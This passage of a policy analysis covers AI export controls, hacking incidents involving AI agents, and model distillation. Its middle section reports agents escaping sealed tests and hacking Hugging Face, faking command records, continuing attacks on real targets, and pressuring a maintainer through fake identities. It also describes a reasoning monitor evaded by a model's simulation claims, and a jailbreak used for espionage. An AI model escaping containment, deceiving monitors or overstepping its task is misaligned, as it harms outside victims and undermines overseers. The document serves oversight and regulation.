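Anthropic might also have relied on the exemption for published software, which Harvard Law Review calls a "plausible out". This argument seems weaker than the other objections, because the exemption covers only software that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Customers could subscribe to Fable 5 but could not download it or pass it on, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners.

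#### The model's answers

Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain equipment or software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes that information for a foreign user, the user has clearly received it, so the government doesn't need to argue that access to the model is a release.

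Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* goes further, arguing that existing law covers such answers whether a person or a machine wrote them. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading US developers with straightforward questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information on at least one category of weapon or equipment that would probably be controlled under the State Department's separate rules for military technology. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the results do not show that it would work.

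However, this argument supports controls on particular answers, while the June letter restricted the whole models and did not specify any outputs. Most of what Fable 5 writes, such as a contract summary or a web page, has nothing to do with a controlled item. According to Mayer Brown, the letter also failed to identify the controlled items that the models were supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use. An answer that the model hasn't written yet closely resembles the potential access that BIS says is not a release.

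Rozenshtein acknowledges that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as preventive, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep controlled answers from foreign users. The legal case would then depend on how serious the Amazon jailbreak was, which the two sides dispute.

The exemption for published information covers an answer that repeats a public notice about a software flaw, and some of the flaws in the Amazon report were already in public catalogues. A newly written exploit for a publicly known flaw might not be exempt. Just Security's article on outputs argues that an answer written for one user is not "published" merely because anyone can use the model.

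### The lawsuit

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, asked the federal court in Washington, D.C., to throw out the order. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company said it would also seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement while the case, *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, continued, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party.

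MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some controls under a separate law on economic emergencies. That argument may not have helped much, because the June letter relied on the export control statute, which has no such protection.

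A week later, in a letter dated June 30, Commerce withdrew the controls and told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped its case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether answering a foreign user's prompt is an export, and Commerce could make the same claim about another model.

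Commerce could also use export law more openly. The regulations have a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that officials have not yet classified permanently. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in that category, so all developers would know which models the control covered.

### Who would keep access under other rules?

Suppose four customers want to use a model to check their software for flaws: a Canadian engineer in Texas on a work visa, a US citizen in Beijing, a permanent resident in Ohio, and a German company with its offices in Germany. The table shows who could use the model without a licence under four possible rules. The list in the third rule covers anyone in China, plus certain organisations elsewhere.

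| Rule | Canadian in Texas | US citizen in Beijing | Permanent resident in Ohio | German company | What the provider must collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nationality:** no foreign persons | No | Yes | Yes | No | Citizenship and US residence status of each user; where each company is incorporated |
| **Location:** US only | Yes | No | Yes | No | Where each user is |
| **Listed countries and organisations** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless listed | Location, employer and company ownership |
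| **Verified identity and purpose** | Yes, if approved | Yes, if approved | Yes, if approved | Yes, if approved | Proof of identity, employer and intended work |

If remote access counts as an export, the June 12 letter excluded everyone who would be excluded by either the nationality rule or the location rule. Of these four customers, only the permanent resident in Ohio was clearly not covered by the letter.

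#### Nationality

A nationality rule has a clear legal cut-off but is hard to enforce. The Ohio resident's foreign passport would not show the right to live permanently in the United States, so the provider would need a second document. If the German company opened an American subsidiary, it would be a US company, but its German employees would still be foreign persons. The provider would have to check each of them and anyone who used the model through a product the subsidiary built.

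The rule is also a poor measure of danger. It would exclude the Canadian engineer, who wants to repair software, but not an American criminal who wants to write ransomware.

Nationality checks are more practical for a developer's own staff. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, security measures and records of who used what. Just Security's article on outputs recommends these plans for AI companies' internal models, since the employer knows its staff and controls their accounts. With such a plan, Commerce could have let Anthropic's foreign engineers keep working on Fable 5 under supervision.

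#### Location

A location rule requires the least personal information, because an internet address roughly shows where a request comes from. But users can disguise their location by routing traffic through another country. The rule would also cut off an American engineer on a business trip to Toronto but not a foreign intelligence officer in Texas.

#### Listed countries and organisations

A list is closer to the concern in Lutnick's letter, which was about military intelligence in particular countries, and it would not affect most allied customers. Providers could screen large business customers against it fairly easily, but they know much less about individual subscribers, and a listed agency could work through a front company. The list would also need to specify whether it applies by location, nationality or employer. The US citizen in Beijing would keep access under a list that covered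 only Chinese citizens or named Chinese organisations.

Current export rules combine several of these tests. In Just Security's example, sending a piece of controlled information to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, sending it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. To apply those rules to a model's answers, a provider would have to know who was asking and where they were, and classify each answer, which can take a human expert hours.

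#### Identity and purpose

Checking a user's identity and purpose comes closest to assessing whether that particular user is dangerous. Commerce moved toward this approach on June 26, when it let approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. If the German company had been approved, its nationality would not have mattered.

This kind of check also requires the most sensitive information, and applicants can lie about their plans. An approved employee might misuse the model, or someone might steal the employee's account. The provider would therefore still need to monitor use, although verified identities would make it easier to trace misuse. Smaller firms and independent researchers might struggle to prove that their work is legitimate.

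Officials could review 100 or so organisations by hand in June, but this would be impractical for Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users. A provider could instead require verification only for high-risk work, such as writing exploits. The Canadian engineer could then repair a web page without verification but would have to apply for it to get help testing an attack. This depends on classifiers that can tell high-risk requests from ordinary ones, so an unverified user could still get past the restriction with a jailbreak.

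#### Place of installation

A government could also control where developers install copies of a model rather than who uses it. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to this by extending export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown.

Under a rule based on where a model is installed, a US developer could need a licence to install a restricted model in a data centre in Frankfurt, but not to let a German company send prompts to the same model in Virginia. The developer knows where it installs its models, so it could comply without checking users' nationality. The rule would also avoid the argument over whether answering a prompt "releases" the model.

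But a foreign hacker could still use the model through its website, so such a rule would do little about the danger that US officials cited in June. It is better suited to keeping foreign actors from obtaining copies of the weights.

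## When should hacking by an AI agent trigger a restriction?

Access rules are meant to keep dangerous people from using a model. But no hostile user was involved in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while their developer, OpenAI, was testing them. A government therefore has to find out what caused a hacking incident before it restricts the model.

The term "agentic hacking" covers three situations. In a directed attack, a person tells an agent to break into something, which shows that the model is capable enough to help and that its safeguards didn't stop it. In an overreach, an agent goes beyond the limits of a legitimate test or task, which raises questions about both the model's behaviour and the operator's containment of it. In a hijacking, attackers take over an AI tool that belongs to the victim. The cause may be that the victim gave the tool too much access,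 and the underlying model may be ordinary.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never planned to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to exploit a piece of software to recover a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

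They got around both limits by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, which they used to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to Sol; the research model did most of the rest.

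Many of these agents had tasks that they could not solve as intended. They soon worked out how to generate the flags by cheating, but wrote in their reasoning that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

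Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, when agents were taking over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and staff linked the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

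OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service in the same way, but the on-call responders told them they did not need to stop it. After the service crashed on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

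The incident reflects badly on both the model and its operator. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then went ahead, although others refused to take part. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

The evidence against OpenAI's public products is much weaker. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Banning the sale of GPT-5.6 would also have done little to prevent the incident. The model mainly responsible was never on sale, so a restriction would have had to stop OpenAI's internal tests.

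### Tests with open internet access

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. In all four, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside partner, were connected to the internet by mistake. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

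The fourth case, from January, was the earliest. According to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings and read personal information.

| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real or out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | An outside organisation's system and personal information | Tried to abandon the task, could not, and carried on |
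| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target; several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package; a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

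Anthropic notified the organisations in the first three cases. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developer intends. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

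The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when researchers re-ran the same situation. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model that says it is in a simulation during this test is correct.

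Anthropic also found that the classifiers on Fable 5, Mythos 5's public counterpart, would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. A regulator responding to such an incident would therefore have to specify whether the restriction covered internal tests, the public product or both.

Days after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI had its own incident. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools during a cyber range exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43. The other was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

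In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who refused to approve the code. UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended every run within an hour. They found no real-world harm, but they acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

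UK AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or attacking outside systems. Faulty prompts also made some tasks look impossible within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Directed attacks and hijacked tools

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group probably backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. According to CBS News, the hackers tricked Claude into treating the work as a job for a legitimate cybersecurity company and used it to collect passwords and steal private data, although only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* reports roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, with AI doing as much as 80% to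 90% of the work.

In this case the agent was doing what its users wanted, so making it more obedient would not have helped. The safeguards had to detect that the users were lying. Verifying customers' identities could have helped more than retraining the model.

Criminals have also used AI to steal money. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) puts losses from cryptocurrency hacks at more than $600 million by April, and links North Korean groups to AI-written deception, deepfakes and automated searches for flaws. But the piece is an AI-generated summary of news reports, and it does not estimate how much the thieves could have stolen without AI.

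A single theft soon far exceeded that total. In late October, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

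If Segal is right, withdrawing the model behind the tool might have removed only one step from the plan, and the thieves could have looked for another way in. Binance could have reduced the danger by limiting what the tool was allowed to do. The model would be more to blame if attackers hijacked tools at many companies and those tools all shared the same model and weakness.

### Five possible thresholds

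A government could choose from several incident thresholds. The cut-offs below are only illustrations:

- **Access:** the attack gets into at least one outside system without permission.
- **Autonomy:** AI carries out at least 80% of the steps.
- **Victims:** the attack breaches at least ten organisations.
- **Loss:** the victims lose at least $100 million.
- **Control:** an agent continues after its operator orders it to stop.

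| Incident | Access | Autonomy | Victims | Loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Yes, on Anthropic's estimate | Only if failed attempts count | Unknown | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | No |
| Mythos 5's software package | Yes | Yes | Only if each affected system counts | Unknown | No |
| UK AISI | None reported | Yes | No | No | No |
| Binance | Yes | No, if Segal is right | No | Yes | No |

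The financial threshold clearly covers only the Binance theft, where the AI model may have contributed least. The autonomy threshold misses that theft but covers the UK AISI incident, which caused no known harm.

Autonomy is also hard to measure. The Decoder reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack. If a person had made 20 decisions during an attack of that size, possibly including the choice of victim and what to steal, AI would still have carried out 99.9% of the steps. An investigator who instead divided the attack into five stages, each started by a person, could reasonably call it human-led. A company's test of its own network would also score high on autonomy if it used an agent, so this measure makes sense only for unauthorised attacks.

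Even counting victims is difficult. OpenAI's technical report says its agents exploited Hugging Face and one other service, while The Decoder mentions compromised credentials on four further platforms. The total could be two or five, and it also depends on whether to count the customers whose data a platform stores.

None of these accounts describes an agent defying a human order to stop. In the Hugging Face case, staff had a chance to stop a run in June and decided not to. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit, but the test gave it no way to do so. The control threshold would be useful in a future emergency, but none of these incidents would have triggered it.

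For that reason, a threshold on the operator's response may be better. OpenAI has adopted one for its most severe alerts. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could check the times in the records without judging what the agent intended.

Unauthorised access is the most practical starting point for a restriction, because the victim can often confirm it and regulators don't need to estimate losses or the model's autonomy. But it is a poor reason for an automatic ban, because a break-in doesn't show that a model has unusual hacking ability. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

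Access could instead trigger an investigation into whether it could happen again, and the restriction could then depend on the cause. If the public version of a model would carry out the same attack, the government would have grounds to limit its sale. If the attack depended on a badly contained test, the developer should stop similar tests until it has fixed the containment. If someone hijacked a customer's tool, the customer may need to restrict the tool's permissions while everyone else continues to use the model.

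### Acting before the harm

A restriction triggered by an incident comes too late for the victim. Testing a model before release avoids this problem in principle, but in these cases the tests themselves caused the harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its pre-release audits.

Governments can act earlier by setting a trigger for near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. For example, a developer might have to pause a test whenever an agent reaches the internet from an environment that should be sealed. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet this way by May 26, more than six weeks before they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. All four of Anthropic's incidents also involved a connection that should not have existed.

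The rule would need a narrow trigger, and a confirmed internet connection from a sealed test is a much better one than a suspicious address in a log. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). A closer review by Claude found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. If every flagged transcript had required a pause, Anthropic could hardly have tested anything.

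This rule would also have missed the UK AISI incident, because UK AISI had allowed internet access. Tests that allow internet access need limits on what an agent does online, such as a ban on contacting real people. UK AISI now plans to monitor its cyber tests as they run, so it can block actions outside their scope.

An incident can also serve as an early warning to those who have not yet been attacked. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal prediction, but the attack did prompt Anthropic to do the review that uncovered its own cases.

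### Protecting companies that report

If disclosure led straight to a restriction, developers would have a reason not to look for incidents, and a company that searched carefully would look worse than one that never searched. Anthropic might have kept its three cases secret for a long time, because the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone else would discover an incident. If reporting it and being caught hiding it would each cost the company a month of lost sales, hiding it has an expected cost of about three days of sales. Reporting would be cheaper only if the penalty for concealment were more than ten months of lost sales. A government can change this by punishing concealment more heavily, reducing the penalty for prompt reports, or making discovery more likely.

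US pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI could have reported the message board in May without fear of losing permission to sell its models. The break-in at Hugging Face would have counted as an accident, so the government could still have acted on it.

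Protection for reporting should not extend to what a company does next, or companies could file a report and carry on as before. If OpenAI had reported its June 27 alert, a regulator could still have asked why the run continued.

Some organisations already disclose near misses voluntarily. METR (2026) described two incidents in which outsiders stole an access key and probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. But voluntary reports vary in detail. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with OpenAI's brief update in late July. OpenAI published its full technical report four weeks later. A standard form would make reports easier to compare, but legislators would still have to set the deadlines.

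### Who holds the logs?

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from records that the companies hold. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, including those of the fourth incident. It found them only while gathering material for METR. A regulator who relied on the July report would have undercounted the incidents and attributed them mainly to operational mistakes.

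Outside investigators can correct such errors if they have enough access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the agreement did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR's broader agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers can use internal systems as an employee would.

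Even honest companies may have unreliable records. Agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate to the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents ran one command but made it look as if they had run another. These were small experiments, and the investigators did not see agents alter the original records. Still, the findings are a good reason to store logs where the agents being tested cannot change them.

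Even a complete log can be misleading. Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor therefore judged that no real harm was occurring. Investigators need records of what an agent did as well as its explanation.

Victims' logs provide a separate check. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records, and OpenAI confirmed the connection partly by comparing stolen credentials with those Hugging Face had already replaced. Small organisations may not keep such detailed records, and two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusions. But if a hacker runs an open model on their own computers, the victim's logs may be the only ones investigators can get.

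## Can copying through a model's outputs be measured well enough to act on?

When a rival copies a model through its outputs, the developer has records of only part of the process. It can see the questions and answers but not the training, which the rival does on other computers.

### How distillation works

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes the usual method of copying a model through its outputs. The copier sends a list of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains a second model, the student, to predict those answers. For each token, the training program calculates a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave the teacher's token, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the student gave the teacher's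 token a 50% chance and 0.11 if it gave it 90%. Finally, the copier tests the student on new questions to see what it learned from the teacher.

Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Some also openly use a rival's model to train their own. Thinking Machines, an American company, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls distillation illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale, but illicit and legitimate distillation use the same training method.

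How much a student model gains depends heavily on the student. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers without the working raised it to only 3%. On the harder MATH problems, worked solutions raised the score from 1% to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% for answers without the working. Some of the GSM8K gain may reflect the student learning how to set out an answer, since under 1% is very low even for a small model.

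A model that is already capable may gain nothing from training on another model's answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B, and the smaller model's score on a maths test went from 68.4% to 67.8%. When the reasoning was removed from the training answers, the score fell to 31.4%. The two models belong to the same family, so the larger model's answers may have contained little that was new to the smaller one.

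More data doesn't always help either. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters performed worse than its teacher no matter how many examples it got, while one with 4 billion overtook the teacher. *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) found that, on a narrow fraud-detection task, the student's gains from the teacher's reasoning levelled off after about 100 examples.

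Copying can transfer habits as well as skills. *Imprinting* (2026) studies how a teacher's behavioural tendencies pass through ordinary task data to students built on different base models. Anthropic says safeguards do not transfer, which is plausible because a classifier sits outside the model and a copier has no reason to keep refusals in its training data. Anthropic also reports that distilled models in its own research gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges they were trained on contained little about those subjects. This is the most worrying finding for a regulator, but Anthropic gave no scores with it.

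### The reported campaigns

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The table combines its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), its September report and a letter to senators dated June 10. Reuters described the letter in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
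|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Coding sessions for training data |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
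| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Written-out reasoning, long tasks, software engineering |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Written-out reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Written-out reasoning, later cyber skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Written-out reasoning |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added. The September report also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's answers from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges.

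Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, account metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

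If Anthropic has described this evidence accurately, it is a good guide to who sent the requests but a weaker guide to what happened to the answers. Outsiders can't check the metadata. Most of Zhipu's traffic was for cleaning up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research infrastructure. Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, showed them the replies as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the replies for training. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that such figures are a provider's allegations, and that using a proxy service doesn't prove a customer is distilling.

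Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June or September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the allegations about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

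### The government's response

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of industrial-scale distillation in a memo on April 23. He thought the copies fell short of the originals but warned that copiers could remove their protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also promised to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable, ASIS International reported.

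Penalties came more slowly. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American products. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that he didn't explain how the government knew, and that Moonshot did not answer a request for comment. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), repeated the charge, named five other firms, and described distillation as the core of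 their development strategy.

Some details in the government's account are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Moonshot could have collected data for a late stage of training in that time, but hardly more. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, not Moonshot. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. These problems don't disprove the broader charge, but they are a reason to want published evidence before the government imposes a penalty.

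In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). It also put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips to China, not over distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

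### What could a threshold measure?

#### Query volume

Volume is the easiest quantity to count. In the campaign described in the June letter, almost 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. The joint advisory refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests very roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. If so, each account averaged about 26,000 tokens a day, which would cost $1.30 a day even at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens.

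Anthropic found that a scam dating-app operator used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. An airline whose customer-service assistant handled the same traffic through a single account would exchange about 169,000 messages a day, or 169 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per message. That is about 6,500 times as much as the average account in the Alibaba campaign.

A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account per day would therefore cut off the airline within ten minutes but not affect the average Alibaba account. Even at the later campaign's peak, when more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the average was below 860 per account. Agentic exchanges can use far more than 1,000 tokens, but so can those of honest programmers.

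#### Linked accounts

Adding up the traffic of linked accounts works better. The campaign in the June letter averaged 640,000 exchanges a day in total, but that is only about four times the airline's traffic. A limit low enough to catch smaller campaigns would also affect many businesses. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack on Gemini that used just 100,000 queries, which the airline would exceed within a day.

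The accounts provide better evidence than their traffic, because a customer such as an airline has no reason to use thousands of false identities. However, linked accounts don't always belong to one organisation, so the links can expose a fraudulent network without showing who copied what. Anthropic found a proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, and some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

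#### Similar prompts

In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

The airline's traffic would also look repetitive, because its software would start every conversation with the same instructions. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed from their own customers, however, were as varied as any other traffic. Repeated attempts to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning are a more specific signal of copying, since few ordinary businesses need to see that reasoning.

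#### The copy's gain in ability

The government's real concern is how much the student model improves, which is also the hardest thing to measure. An investigator would need the student from before and after distillation, and ideally a third version trained for just as long on other data, but the copier holds all of these.

The measured effect of copying also depends on when the student is tested. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a student began with 40% accuracy on olympiad problems, fell to between 15% and 25% within ten training steps, and took up to 55 steps to recover before it improved. The student had started to imitate the teacher's long reasoning before it could carry it out. In a test during this drop, copying would have appeared to make the model worse.

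Public benchmarks don't show whether a developer caught up through copying or its own work. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158 on an index that combines more than 50 tests, but Moonshot's engineers could have come that close either way. Inherited habits might help identify the model that was copied, but they wouldn't show how much ability came with them. A model could also acquire these habits indirectly. If Kimi picked one up from Claude, Inkling might have got it from Kimi without anyone at Thinking Machines sending Claude a prompt.

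### Does distillation turn access into a release?

Harvard Law Review expected the Commerce Department to cite distillation in defense of its June order. The department could argue that letting a foreign user query a model amounts to handing over the technology if that user can collect enough answers to train a similar model.

Harvard Law Review replies mainly by comparison with object code, which a foreign person in the United States can receive without the transfer counting as a deemed export. It also relies on the department's position that potential access is not a release.

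The 2026 campaigns weaken the point about potential access, because saving millions of answers goes beyond potential access, but they don't weaken the comparison with object code. Someone with object code has the whole working program, while a distilled student model has its own weights and may be much weaker than its teacher. But the comparison only helps users inside the United States, and the accused laboratories are in China.

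The department's argument would also be hard to limit. Under it, every foreign user of a controlled American model would be receiving controlled technology, because anyone can save a chatbot's answers. A case against serving one customer known to be distilling would be much stronger. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

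### Would withdrawing the model help?

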